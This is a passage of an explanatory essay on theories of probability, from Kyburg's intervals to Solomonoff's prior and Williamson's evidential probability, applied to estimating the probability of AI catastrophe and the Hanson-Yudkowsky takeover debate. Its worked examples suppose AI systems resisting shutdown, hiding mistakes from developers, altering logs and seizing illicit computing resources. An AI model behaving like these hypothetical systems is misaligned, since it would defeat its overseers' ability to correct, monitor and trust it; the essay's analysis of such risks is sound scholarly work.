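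The American philosopher Henry Kyburg built a theory of probability around this problem. He wrote his doctoral thesis on Keynes and other Cambridge philosophers under Ernest Nagel, who favoured frequency theories. Kyburg agreed with Keynes that probability is a logical relation between a claim and a body of evidence, but he thought every probability must rest on frequencies and that its value is an interval, not a single number. He published the first version of the theory in 1961, and he and Choh Man Teng set out a mature version in their 2001 book *Uncertain Inference*.

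### What counts as evidence

Kyburg starts from the statements a person accepts. The person may accept a statement if its risk of error is below some small threshold, and she then treats it as true unless she finds a reason to withdraw it. Kyburg therefore thought a theory of uncertain evidence like Jeffrey's was unnecessary.

Acceptance of this kind leads to Kyburg's lottery paradox. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If 0.99 is enough for acceptance, we may accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, although we know that one will win. Kyburg resolved the paradox by denying that someone who accepts several statements must also accept that they are all true. A regulator could likewise accept, for each of 1,000 AI systems, that it will not cause an accident, without accepting that there will be no accidents.

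Sampling can add frequencies to the evidence. Mathematically, at least 95% of all possible samples of 2,000 come within five percentage points of the true proportion, whatever that proportion is. Suppose an engineer tests 2,000 AI systems and 12% of them resist being switched off. If she knows of nothing unusual about her sample, she can give a probability of at least 0.95 to the claim that between 7% and 17% of all such systems resist. If 0.95 is enough for acceptance, she accepts the claim, and the probability that the next system will resist is the interval [0.07, 0.17]. Kyburg needs only the sample and some mathematics for this inference, whereas Carnap would have needed a prior.

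Peden notes that Kyburg's theory has hardly any priors. Truths of logic and mathematics get the interval [1, 1], their negations get [0, 0], and everything else gets [0, 1]. Without evidence, the probability of AI catastrophe is therefore [0, 1], which avoids the contradictions that the principle of indifference led to in the cube factory example.

### Three rules for conflicting frequencies

Two intervals conflict if neither contains the other. For example, [0.2, 0.4] conflicts with [0.3, 0.6] and with [0.7, 0.8], but not with [0.1, 0.9]. When a case belongs to several classes, Kyburg and Teng apply three rules in order.

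The rule of richness applies when two frequencies conflict and one of them comes from a fuller description of how the case arose. Suppose one urn holds 10 balls, 9 of them red, and another holds 90 balls, 9 of them red. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and then draws a ball. Of the 100 balls, 18% are red, but repeated trials of the toss and draw would produce a red ball 50% of the time. We discard the 18% figure because it uses only the distribution of colours, while the 50% figure uses the joint distribution of urns and colours.

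The rule of specificity applies to the conflicting frequencies that remain. If we know that one class is part of the other, we discard the frequency for the broader class. A life insurer with conflicting death rates for smokers and for smokers over 70 should use the rate for smokers over 70 for a 75-year-old smoker.

The last rule, precision, determines the final interval. We form every group of the remaining intervals that contains every remaining interval that conflicts with any of its members. For each group, we find the shortest interval that covers all of it, and the shortest of these covers is the probability. If two intervals do not conflict, we use the narrower one. Peden's example is a coin that nobody has tossed. Its own frequency of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, but coins in general land heads about half the time, so the probability is about [0.5, 0.5]. If two intervals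 conflict and neither of the first two rules applies, we have to cover both, so the probability that the swan in the zoo is white is [0.1, 0.9].

An earlier version of the theory used exact frequencies. According to *Objective Probability*, a short exposition of Kyburg's approach, that version gave no probability when two classes had different frequencies and we did not know that one included the other. Using intervals solves this problem and guarantees that every case has some reference class, since we know at least that any proportion lies between 0 and 1.

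The rules changed over the years. *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge* presents them as the Bayesian, Subset and Superset Principles. In *Computing Reference Classes* (1986), Loui described a first computer implementation and asked how much of Kyburg's system was "philosophical fat". In *A Modification to Evidential Probability* (1991), Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg acknowledged that conflicting classes with no known subset relation had been a problem for the system, and proposed a method that gives narrower intervals. Two followers of Kyburg who use different versions of his rules could therefore disagree about a probability.

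### Two classes for advanced AI

*Objective Probability* makes no distinction between unique and repeatable events, so Kyburg would have rejected the objection that AI catastrophe is a one-off event with no reference class. Any particular coin toss, like the arrival of advanced AI, happens only once.

Suppose a woman accepts two statistics, both invented for this example. Between 0% and 2% of new general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, cause a catastrophe for the people who adopt them. Between 30% and 80% of arrivals of a more capable competitor cause a catastrophe for the group already there. She also accepts that advanced AI would be both a general-purpose technology and a more capable competitor. The intervals [0, 0.02] and [0.3, 0.8] conflict, and neither class contains the other. Richness and specificity don't apply, so by precision, the probability of catastrophe is the interval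 that covers both, [0, 0.8].

The more specific class of things that are both general-purpose technologies and more capable competitors gives her no reason to discard the other two classes. Nobody has observed a member of it, so its interval is [0, 1], which contains the other two intervals and conflicts with neither. Specificity only allows her to discard a frequency that conflicts with a more specific one. If she always used the most specific class, she would get [0, 1] for nearly everything, because every event is the only member of some class.

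| Intervals she accepts | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Technologies [0, 0.02] | [0, 0.02] |
| Technologies [0, 0.02], competitors [0.3, 0.8] | [0, 0.8] |
| The same two, and [0, 1] for things that are both | [0, 0.8] |
| The same two, and [0.1, 0.4] for things that are both | [0.1, 0.4] |

The second row shows that learning more can widen the interval. Her interval was narrow and reassuring before she thought about competitors. Her new probability is less precise, but Keynes would have agreed that it has more weight because it rests on more evidence.

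If two researchers both accept these frequencies but put the risk at 2% and 50%, neither estimate is the one the evidence supports, because the evidence doesn't support any single number. On Kyburg's theory, it supports the two ends of the interval as bounds and gives no reason to choose a point between them, so the interval is not a range of reasonable credences.

### The dispute over reference classes for AI

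In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how suddenly advanced AI would arrive and whether a single project could use it to take over the world. Hanson favoured what psychologists call the outside view, predicting from the record of similar cases instead of the details of the case at hand. He compared advanced AI to the largest past changes in economic growth, including the beginnings of farming and industry. Growth became far faster after each, but no small group gained control of everything. Yudkowsky replied that the outside view works when the new case has the same sort of causes as the old ones, as when students predict how long their theses will take. He did not think past economies were like a mind that can redesign itself, and thought the evolution of human intelligence was a more relevant comparison.

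The same disagreement appears among forecasters. Lohn describes a study in which a concerned group put the probability of an AI existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. The concerned forecasters gave weight to the precedent of more intelligent species driving less intelligent ones extinct, while the sceptics thought sweeping changes tend to be slow. Lohn adds that the concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with many steps, so the choice of precedent explains only part of the gap.

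Someone following Kyburg could keep Hanson's class, but it would not narrow the interval much. If there have been three such changes and none was a catastrophe, a standard 95% upper limit on the frequency is 63%, even if we generously assume that the three are like a random sample. One of them may also have been a catastrophe, since the Neanderthals died out after modern humans arrived, if that arrival counts as one of the changes.

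The competitor class is hard to count for a different reason. Most species that have encountered humans still exist, but most of the largest mammals of Australia and the Americas died out after humans arrived. Researchers dispute how far humans were responsible. Humans are large mammals, so if these frequencies conflict, specificity favours the one for large mammals. Perhaps humans also belong to a still narrower class, animals that built their competitor and could foresee its arrival, but nobody has frequencies for that class.

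Sceptics also point to the long record of failed predictions that the world was about to end. This is a class of predictions rather than technologies, but Kyburg gave the same probability to any two statements that we know to have the same truth value. The prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe is true exactly when AI will cause one, so the frequency with which such predictions have come true can be used to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. However, the record is bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be alive to count a correct prediction of human extinction.

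Even a very strong record of failed predictions would not lower the upper end of [0, 0.8]. If the interval for such predictions were [0, 0.01], it would conflict with [0.3, 0.8], and the cover would still be [0, 0.8]. Ten more reassuring classes would make no difference, because Kyburg's method does not average. The result depends on which conflicting classes survive, not on how many there are on each side. A sceptic therefore cannot lower the upper end just by thinking of more comparisons, but one alarming class can determine it by itself.

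Kyburg had to restrict what counts as a reference class. For example, a class made up of advanced AI and nine past catastrophes has the interval [0.9, 1], because at least 90% of its members are catastrophes. Admitting it would widen the probability of AI catastrophe to [0, 1]. Kyburg and Teng exclude such classes by specifying in advance which descriptions may define a reference class. Frequencies alone don't determine that list, so the theory has a problem similar to Carnap's problem of choosing basic properties. Most people would exclude the class of nine catastrophes plus AI, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about much less artificial classes.

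In 2010 Yudkowsky complained that people were using the outside view to end discussions, by declaring one class to be the right one and refusing to consider how AI works. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2021 that people had stretched the phrase to cover almost anything, including loose analogies and deference to experts, and that they should say which they meant. Kyburg's theory partly supports both complaints. Calling a class the outside view gives it no special authority, and a loose analogy without a known frequency has an interval of [0, 1], so it cannot narrow the result.

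### Belief and plausibility

Lohn's brief for CSET recommends a different way to show how much people don't know. Policymakers would still ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but they would also ask how strong the evidence for one is and how strong the evidence against it is. The technical term for the strength of the evidence for a claim is "belief". The claim's plausibility is 1 minus the strength of the evidence against it.

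Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die with one face known to be a star, two known to be blank and three unseen. The belief in rolling a star is 1/6 and the plausibility is 4/6. He writes this as three numbers that add up to 1, [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], for the evidence in favour, the evidence against and ignorance. He calculates the probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two, 1/6 ÷ 3/6, which gives 1/3.

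This can distinguish people who state the same p(doom). Forecasters with the numbers [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] both give catastrophe a probability of 0.25. The first claims to know everything relevant, while the second has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe almost entirely plausible. People with very different probabilities can also agree about the evidence for catastrophe. The probability is 0.001 for [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and 0.25 for [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], so the sceptical and concerned groups might differ only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much they don't know.

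For the die, Kyburg's probability is also [1/6, 4/6], because we know that between one and four of the six faces have stars. But Kyburg's numbers must come from known frequencies, whereas Lohn's can be an expert's judgement of how strong the evidence is. Lohn admits that such judgements are, like probabilities, "attempts to quantify the unknowable".

The two approaches also combine evidence differently. Lohn describes two rules for combining independent assessments. Both rules take every pair of answers, one from each assessment, and multiply their strengths. Some of the total falls on contradictory pairs, where one assessment supports catastrophe and the other supports safety. Dempster's rule discards this part and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance. Suppose we treat the invented intervals [0, 0.02] and [0.3, 0.8] as the belief and plausibility of catastrophe.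 The strengths for catastrophe, safety and ignorance are then [0, 0.98, 0.02] in the first assessment and [0.3, 0.2, 0.5] in the second. The contradictory part is 0.98 × 0.3, or 0.294, and the part that supports catastrophe is 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.006.

| Method | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Kyburg | 0 | 0.8 |
| Dempster's rule | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Yager's rule | 0.006 | 0.310 |

With Dempster's rule the alarming class has almost no effect, because under the other assessment it is nearly certain that there will be no catastrophe. The rule is meant for independent sources, such as two witnesses who have not spoken to each other, but two ways of classifying one event are not independent. Kyburg showed in *Bayesian and Non-Bayesian Evidential Updating* that, for uncertain evidence, this kind of updating gives intervals that lie inside those from applying Bayes' theorem to a set of probability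 functions, and may be narrower. Someone who used it could therefore claim more precision than the evidence justified. Lohn accepts that having several rules with "strange and varied outcomes" is an important shortcoming.

### Conditioning and imprecise classes

Isaac Levi objected in 1977 that Kyburg's probabilities conflict with conditioning. Suppose exactly 10% of all AI systems fail a safety check. One system comes from a developer whose failure rate is either 5% or 30%, and we have no frequencies to indicate which. The developer's interval, [0.05, 0.3], contains 0.1, so the precision rule gives this system a 0.1 probability of failing. If we then learned the developer's rate, the specificity rule would change the probability to 0.05 or 0.3.

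A person who updates by conditioning can plan to do this only if her present credence of 0.1 is a weighted average of 0.05 and 0.3. She must be 80% confident that the rate is 5%, since 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.1. But Kyburg's theory gives the claim that the rate is 5% a probability of [0, 1], because nothing in the evidence supports 80%. If she instead considers every possible credence in the 5% rate, her probability of failure is anything from 0.05 to 0.3 rather than exactly 0.1.

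Kyburg accepted the conflict and rejected conditioning as a general rule. *Objective Probability* claims that his theory preserves every use of Bayes' theorem that known frequencies justify, as with the factory's three engines. Without such frequencies, he thought people should work out the probability again from their new evidence. This reply is consistent, but it limits anyone who wants to update a p(doom) as evidence comes in. She could use the likelihood ratio of a new finding to change her interval only if she had frequencies to support it.

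Another objection is that when a broad class has a precise frequency, a small change in what we know about a narrower class can change the probability too much. Suppose between 10% and 12% of all AI systems fail the check, and a few tests of one developer's systems show only that between 10% and 90% of them fail. The second interval contains the first, so the probability for the developer's next system is [0.10, 0.12]. If the lower limit for the developer were 11% instead of 10%, the intervals would conflict, and specificity would give [0.11, 0.90]. Wallmann argues in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision in Direct Inference* that Kyburg and Teng's treatment of such cases leads to unreasonable probabilities. *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* develops an alternative, which is to estimate a precise frequency for the narrower class and use that.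 For advanced AI, this would mean estimating a frequency for a class with no observed cases.

### Intervals too wide to act on

An interval of [0, 0.8] is little help in making a decision. The company in the earlier launch example, which gains 10 if its system is safe and loses 50 if it is dangerous, should launch if the probability of danger is below 1/6. It should therefore launch if the interval for that probability is [0, 0.02], and not if it is [0.3, 0.8]. With [0, 0.8], the expected utility of launching could be anywhere from −38 to +10.

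Kyburg's rule for such cases was to reject an act only if its highest possible expected utility is below the lowest for some alternative, so the company may launch or not. When the lower end of the interval is 0, the rule would never require a precaution that has any drawback, even if the upper end were 0.8. A more cautious company could judge each act by its lowest expected utility and decide not to launch, but the evidence does not require this way of treating uncertainty.

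A defender of Kyburg can reply that a single number would settle the decision only by adding information nobody has. If one official picks 2% from the interval and another picks 50%, they will reach opposite decisions with equal confidence. If they keep the interval, they at least know that more data about the two classes, or about things that belong to both, would be worth having.

### Does everyone have this problem?

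Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability, not only those based on frequencies. A logical theorist has to decide which evidence a probability should be relative to. A personalist who requires credences to match known frequencies has to choose which frequencies to use, as Kyburg did. A pure personalist can avoid the choice, but only because she allows any coherent credence, so her theory provides no guidance about which one to have.

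Hájek concluded that probabilities are fundamentally conditional. The probability of catastrophe may be 0.01 given that advanced AI is a new general-purpose technology, and 0.5 given that it is a more capable competitor, without contradiction, like the detective's probabilities on different days. But someone deciding whether to build advanced AI knows that both descriptions apply, and still has to decide what to do with the two numbers. Kyburg would keep the whole interval when nothing in the evidence favours either class, and anyone who wants a single number needs a further principle for choosing one.

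## Maximum entropy and Solomonoff's universal prior, from 1957

In 1957 the American physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed a principle for choosing one set of probabilities when the evidence allows many. In *Prior Probabilities* (1968), Jaynes held that two people with the same relevant prior information should assign the same prior probabilities. He thought personal probability belonged to psychology and had no place in applied statistics.

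### The distribution that assumes least

Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread over the possibilities:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Jaynes's rule is to adopt the distribution with the highest entropy that agrees with what one knows. If a person knows only that there are n possibilities, each gets a probability of 1/n, as under the principle of indifference. But the rule can also use partial information, such as an average.

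Suppose a regulator knows that every AI system causes zero, one or two serious incidents in its first year, and that the average is 4/7. Many distributions have that average, including these:

| No incidents | One | Two | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 0.86 |
| 3/7 | 4/7 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 1.38 |

The first row gives zero probability to exactly one incident, and the second gives zero probability to two, but the regulator doesn't know that either outcome is impossible. The third row has the highest entropy of any distribution with this average, so she should give the next system a 1/7 probability of causing two incidents.

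Jaynes limited the rule to "testable" information, meaning that one can check whether a proposed distribution agrees with it. An average is testable. As an example of untestable information, he gave the statement that a man called Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. This may be relevant if Jones is wise, but it sets no exact constraint on the distribution. The rule therefore cannot use much of the evidence about AI catastrophe, including the alarm of experienced researchers and plausible arguments that advanced systems would seek power.

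Jaynes also conceded that maximum entropy gives conflicting answers for continuous quantities, as indifference did in the cube factory. He proposed finding the changes that turn a problem into an equivalent one and requiring the prior to stay the same under them. If the unit of length should make no difference, for example, ranges of length whose endpoints have the same ratio must be equally probable. A side between 1/4 and 1/2 of a metre is then as probable as one between 1/2 and 1 metre. Using area or volume gives the same answer, because ranges with equal ratios of length also have equal ratios of area and volume. But the side can be halved forever, and infinitely many ranges cannot all have the same positive probability, so someone would still have to choose a smallest cube.

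The result also depends on the choice of language, as it did for Carnap. Jon Williamson (not the Timothy Williamson mentioned earlier) defends a version of Jaynes's theory in *Philosophies of Probability* (2005). In his example, someone whose only word for describing books is "colourful" gives a probability of 1/2 that a book is not colourful, while someone with separate, unconnected words for red, blue and green gives a probability of 1/8 that the same book is none of these. Williamson replies that a language reflects knowledge about the world, as when people who live among snow have dozens of words for it. That may be right for snow, which people have long observed, but a group with many words for ways that AI could go wrong may only have spent more time thinking about them.

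Jon Williamson concedes that when several probability functions fit everything a person knows, her empirical evidence warrants them all equally. His main reason for choosing the least committed one is caution. A doctor who cannot tell whether a patient has meningitis or flu should not give meningitis a probability of zero, because missing it would be dangerous. This is a good reason to take AI catastrophe seriously, but it concerns the harm a mistake could do. Someone who wants to know only what the evidence supports would be left with the whole set of functions, much as Kyburg was left with an interval.

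### Weighing hypotheses by program length

Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who had studied under Carnap at the University of Chicago, published a more general prior in 1964. Like Carnap, he wanted a function that would give the probability of a hypothesis given any evidence, but he replaced Carnap's simple languages with computer programs.

Solomonoff treated the observations as a string of 0s and 1s, and each hypothesis as a program that could have produced them. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which is the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a string x is the total weight of the programs that would print it:

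M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over every program p whose output begins with x

The probability that the next digit is 1 equals M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Suppose the string so far, x, is 01010101, and only two programs fit it. A 12-bit program prints "01" forever, and a 22-bit program prints "01" four times and then only 1s. The shorter program has 1,024 (2^10) times the weight of the longer one, so the probability that the next digit is 0 is 1,024/1,025.

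This prior avoids two of Carnap's difficulties. Every pattern that a program can produce has a probability above zero, so someone using the prior could come to accept a universal law. Putnam proved that no computable function can learn every computable pattern, but his proof does not apply to Solomonoff's function, which is not computable. Calculating M(x) exactly requires knowing which programs will eventually print x. No program can determine that in every case, so people can only approximate the prior.

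The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Let K_A(h) be the length of the shortest program for hypothesis h in language A. If a translator of c bits lets a computer that runs A also run programs written in B, then

K_A(h) ≤ K_B(h) + c

The same holds in the other direction, with its own constant. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes program lengths by at most a constant, which is the same for every hypothesis. A small constant hardly matters when the relevant evidence runs to millions of bits.

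When there is little relevant evidence, the choice of programming language matters a lot. Suppose the shortest program for a future with an AI catastrophe is 10 bits longer than the shortest one for a safe future. The odds of catastrophe are then 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1%. In another language the two programs might be equally long, making the probability 50%. If the translators between the languages are 10 bits long in each direction, one program can become 10 bits shorter while the other becomes 10 bits longer, so the odds can change by a factor of up to 2^20, or about a million. Translators between real programming languages usually take thousands of bits.

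### "Subjectively objective"

Jaynes strongly influenced Yudkowsky, who debated Hanson about reference classes. In *Probability is Subjectively Objective*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls Jaynes a "master of the art" and agrees with him that probability is in the mind.

But Yudkowsky denies that people can therefore choose their probabilities as they like. If a lottery sells 100 million tickets and has one winner, a man who thinks his ticket has a 90% chance is no more likely to win. His probabilities may be coherent, and he may think everyone else's figure is wrong, but Yudkowsky would still not expect him to win. When Yudkowsky calculates the probability, he is thinking about lottery balls, not about his own mind, so the answer does not seem to be up to him.

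Yudkowsky admits that the calculation depends on a prior. He recommends Jaynes's habit of always writing P(A | I) rather than P(A), where I is one's prior information, and he says there is no way back to "an ideal ghost of perfect emptiness" that has no prior. Someone who expected the universe to favour complicated explanations would defend a different calculation. Yudkowsky's argument explains why a person cannot treat her own p(doom) as a matter of taste. Nearly everyone's prior gives the same answer in the lottery, but the argument does not settle a dispute between 2% and 50%, since both people can find their figures objective in this sense.

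### The argument that p(doom) measures a framework

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, a February 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses Solomonoff's theory to argue that no single p(doom) is the right one. The argument accepts Bayesian reasoning and assumes a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power. The post calls a probability "canonical" if it is stable across reasonable scientific frameworks given the available evidence. The probability of a large asteroid hitting the Earth is canonical, because astronomers' estimates converge as they collect more data on orbits.

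The post takes its example of rival frameworks from Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Bostrom compared building advanced AI to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, and Yudkowsky answered with a parable about an approaching asteroid. The author treats each framework as a programming language, but stresses that this is only an illustration. Bostrom's paper considers values of p(doom) from 1% to 99% without defending a particular one.

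According to the author, a model that predicts catastrophe and one that predicts safety fit the history of AI so far about equally well. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, so people's posteriors are close to their priors, and they disagree about as much as before. If everything observed so far is 1.05 times as probable on the catastrophe model as on the safety model, a prior of 1% becomes 1.05% and a prior of 50% becomes 51.2%.

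One might hope that averaging over many models, including moderate ones, would bring the frameworks closer together. The author replies that changing the language can make a whole group of models simpler and another group more complicated. Suppose one group gives catastrophe a probability of 90% and the other gives it 1%. Framework A describes the high-risk group in fewer bits, and framework B describes the low-risk group in fewer bits. With a likelihood ratio of 1, the averages are:

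| Advantage of the simpler group | p(doom) in A | p(doom) in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| 1 bit | 60.3% | 30.7% |
| 5 bits | 87.3% | 3.7% |
| 10 bits | 89.9% | 1.1% |

With an advantage of 10 bits, the averages differ almost as much as the two groups do. The author argues that this does not make every p(doom) acceptable, because the invariance theorem limits how far two frameworks can diverge. But the author also calls the translation cost "massive", and a limit that large allows almost any divergence between the two groups' figures.

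New evidence may not help either, because it can move the frameworks' estimates in opposite directions. The author imagines that a company releases a model that finds many unknown security flaws in software. In Yudkowsky's framework, this shows that AI is getting ahead of people's ability to control it, so the risk rises. In Bostrom's, it is a warning that prompts governments to regulate AI in time, so the risk falls. The author models the gap between the frameworks as a random walk. If the gap is 10 bits, each finding changes it by one bit, and 40% of findings widen it, closing the gap takes 50 findings on average. If 49% widen it, closing it takes 500, and if more than half do, it may never close.

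The post's remaining argument concerns the event itself, an existential catastrophe, which people often define as the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Estimating its probability by simulating many futures requires a program that labels each one "catastrophe" or "no catastrophe". The program has to stop after a finite number of steps, but humanity might recover or collapse afterwards, so any such program will misclassify some futures. The author argues that reducing these errors takes extra information that neither computation nor data can supply, so people have to take it from their own frameworks. The author suspects that the best programs of a given length in two languages would disagree about which futures are catastrophes, but could not prove it and asked readers for help.

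### Does the evidence fit both models equally well?

The post claims to prove that more data cannot settle the matter, but its main theorem begins with the condition "If screening holds". Screening means that the models give the evidence nearly equal likelihoods, so the evidence hardly discriminates between them. The post assumes this, but whether it is true is an empirical question.

The author says that even a thousand years of safe AI would not settle the dispute, but that depends on the models being compared. A model that gives catastrophe a 1% probability every year gives a thousand safe years a probability of about 0.004%, so its odds relative to a model on which AI is certain to be safe would fall by a factor of about 23,000. As with the failed predictions of doom, one might object that nobody could have observed an extinction. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues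 against the claim that this biases estimates of risk from the historical record. The author's claim is more plausible for a model on which catastrophe becomes possible only once AI reaches some level nobody has yet built, because safe years before then would not count against that model.

Besides uneventful years, the evidence also includes tests of AI systems. Suppose the catastrophic model predicts that systems will hide their mistakes from developers in 30% of tests, and the safe model predicts 10%. If systems hide them in 30 out of 100 independent tests, the likelihood ratio is 3^30 × (0.7/0.9)^70, or nearly 5 million, in favor of the catastrophic model. That is about 22 bits, more than enough to overcome a 10-bit difference in the priors. Someone who favors the safe model could reply that systems often hide mistakes but developers will fix the problem in time. This revised model fits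 the tests as well as the catastrophic one does. But its predictions about developers can also be tested, and in Solomonoff's theory the added assumption usually makes the program longer.

The security flaws example has a similar weakness. The author's proof assumes that two frameworks assign the evidence the same probability under each fully specified model. The evidence can still raise the probability of catastrophe in general in one framework and lower it in the other, because they give different weights to the models in which catastrophe happens. But if one side expects governments to respond to the flaws and the other doesn't, what governments do next is evidence about which side is right.

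The author also assumes, without giving a figure, that translating between the frameworks takes many bits. A long translation allows the frameworks to disagree but doesn't guarantee it, because disagreement depends on how much longer one hypothesis is than the other in each language. If a framework has no simple way to express "an AI system with goals its developers did not intend", the hypothesis that such systems will cause a catastrophe and the hypothesis that they won't both need the same long definition, which largely cancels when their lengths are compared. The author says only that "perhaps" the frameworks reverse which futures are simple. However, the reversal does not have to be large. Ten bits are roughly the information in a couple of typed characters, and nobody knows the right programming language for AI risk that precisely.

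The difficulty with permanent loss affects only some definitions of p(doom). If doom means human extinction by 2100, the outcome could be checked in that year. But Greaves notes that analysts of existential risk are at least as concerned about non-extinction outcomes that would be similarly bad. For those outcomes, the author is right that two people may be giving probabilities for different events.

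### The exchange in the comments

A commenter on *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* asked about intelligent aliens who see a meteor the size of the Moon approaching their planet, which no meteor has ever hit. The commenter suggested that the aliens could surely predict extinction from physics. The author agreed, but replied that the aliens would have seen the same mechanisms at work elsewhere, whereas people disagree about what the mechanisms of AI catastrophe are.

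The commenter also thought that everyday facts about algorithms, economics and geopolitics contain more than enough evidence for an ideal reasoner to overcome its prior. The commenter argued that people who discuss AI risk appeal to models of how the world works, which others can test against different facts, and that an ideal reasoner could even simulate a million civilisations building superintelligence, atom by atom. The author answered that unlimited computing power does not supply missing data. The reasoner would not know which of the possible universes to simulate, and if two models predicted the present equally well, it could not choose between them by calculating more. Even with a perfect simulation, it would still have to decide whether the final arrangement of atoms counted as doom.

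The author's answer about simulation is sound, because the commenter assumed the reasoner already knew the true laws. The commenter has the better argument about everyday evidence, because the aliens learned about meteors by studying smaller objects, and researchers can likewise study how training shapes the goals of existing systems. The author's reply again assumes that both models predict these results equally well. Existing systems may still tell us little about much more capable ones, in which case the premise would be true for the part of the question that matters most.

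The author thinks people can escape the problem if those with rival frameworks agree in advance on an observable event that must come before a catastrophe and on what observing it would mean. One suggested event is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources on its own. If the catastrophic model gave this event a 20% probability each year and the safe model gave it 2%, five years without it would favour the safe model by a factor of about 2.8.

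## Williamson's probability relative to what is known, from 2000

Carnap, Jaynes and Solomonoff all tried to define the initial prior by a formula, and each time the result depended on a choice of language. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson did without a formula. In *Knowledge and Its Limits*, published in 2000, he assumed that there is an initial prior P and concentrated on what counts as evidence. His answer was that a person's evidence is everything she knows, and nothing else. The probability of a hypothesis h for her is therefore

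P(h | everything she knows)

This is her knowledge-relative evidential probability. To calculate a p(doom) of this kind, she would need to know what she knows and what values P has, and both are difficult to know.

### Evidence as knowledge

In *E = K, but what about R?*, Williamson describes three roles for evidence. It rules out hypotheses inconsistent with it, good hypotheses explain it, and probabilities are conditional on it. False evidence would serve these roles badly, since it would rule out some true hypotheses. The evidence must also be available to the person, and Williamson takes the obvious kind of availability to be knowledge. Nobody can know something false, so on this view all evidence is true.

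Making probability relative to what is known excludes the false certainties that Carnap's requirement of total evidence seemed to allow. In Williamson's example, a Holocaust denier may be certain and perfectly consistent but still lacks evidence, because the relevant evidence is a large body of public historical facts.

True evidence can support a false conclusion. If someone skilfully frames a woman for a crime, the fingerprints really are where the police found them, and she is probably guilty given the known facts.

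### A prior that is nobody's credence

Williamson says P measures something like how plausible hypotheses are in themselves, before any investigation. P obeys the probability axioms. He thinks Carnap's attempt to define it by the form of sentences was hopeless, because "green" and "grue" differ in meaning but not in form. "Before" does not refer to a time, and nobody, not even a newborn baby, has P as their credences.

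Williamson argues that P(h | e) need not equal the credence that a perfectly rational person with evidence e would have in h. Suppose T is a complicated logical truth, and our evidence makes it very probable that nobody is confident of T. Since T has a probability of 1, the claim "T is true, and nobody is confident of T" is also very probable on our evidence. But a perfectly rational person would not have a high credence in that claim, because if she did, she would be confident of T, and the second half of the claim would be false.

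This is why he refuses to define evidential probability by bets or any other test of behaviour. Such a test measures the credences of whoever takes it, and even a perfectly rational person's betting odds could differ from the probabilities on our evidence. He compares probability to the idea of a set. Mathematicians developed set theory without first defining "set", and their axioms gradually made the idea clearer. The comparison supports his refusal to start with a definition, but people agree much less about particular values of P, especially for claims about AI, than mathematicians did about particular sets.

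### How a probability of 1 can fall

Anything a person knows has probability 1 for her, because P(e | e) = 1. This does not mean she should bet her life against a penny on it, since evidential probabilities are not credences.

On Williamson's account, a probability of 1 can later fall. This cannot happen under ordinary conditioning or under Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. Williamson instead starts again from P at each moment and conditions it on whatever the person knows then. If she sees a coin land heads and later forgets, the probability that it landed heads falls from 1 to 1/2. As long as she loses no knowledge, his rule gives the same results as conditioning.

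New evidence can also destroy old knowledge. In Williamson's example, someone sees a red ball and a black ball go into an empty bag. She then draws a ball 10,000 times, putting it back each time, and always gets the red one. This can happen by chance, but she will reasonably begin to doubt that the other ball was black. Although it was black, she no longer knows this, and the probability that it was black falls below 1. An engineer who learns from an accurate log that an AI agent stayed within its limits could likewise lose that knowledge if she later found out that agents had altered other logs.

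### Not knowing one's own evidence

A zoo visitor sees a mule cleverly painted to look like a zebra. He thinks he knows that he saw a zebra, so he thinks this is part of his evidence. He is wrong and has no way of telling. People can therefore be mistaken about their evidential probabilities even if they calculate perfectly.

Conversely, Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, describes people who know something although their evidence makes it almost certain that they don't. His model fits an inspector who can judge only roughly how dangerous an AI system is. The danger is low, medium or high, each with an initial probability of 1/3, and she can rule out a level only if it is two steps from the true one. If the danger is in fact low, she knows that it isn't high. But for all she knows it is medium, and in that case she wouldn't know that it isn't high. The probability, on her evidence,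 that she knows it isn't high is therefore only 1/2. If the medium level covers 99 cases, each initially as probable as the single low case, that probability falls to 1/100. The probability of high danger on her evidence is still 0, but it would be reckless for her to announce that figure.

A person can even know in advance which way her probability will move. Williamson imagines a simple creature with two temperature detectors. One records "not cold" whenever it isn't cold, the other records "not hot" whenever it isn't hot, and the creature cannot notice that a record is missing. Hot, mild and cold weather are equally probable, so the probability of extreme weather starts at 2/3. If the weather is mild, the creature gets both records and the probability falls to 0. If it is hot, the creature learns only that it is not cold, and the probability falls to 1/2. If it is cold, the creature learns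 only that it is not hot, and the probability again falls to 1/2. The probability is therefore certain to fall. In the example about Good's theorem, the engineer who planned to read transcripts expected her later credence to equal her present one on average, but Williamson's probabilities don't always behave this way.

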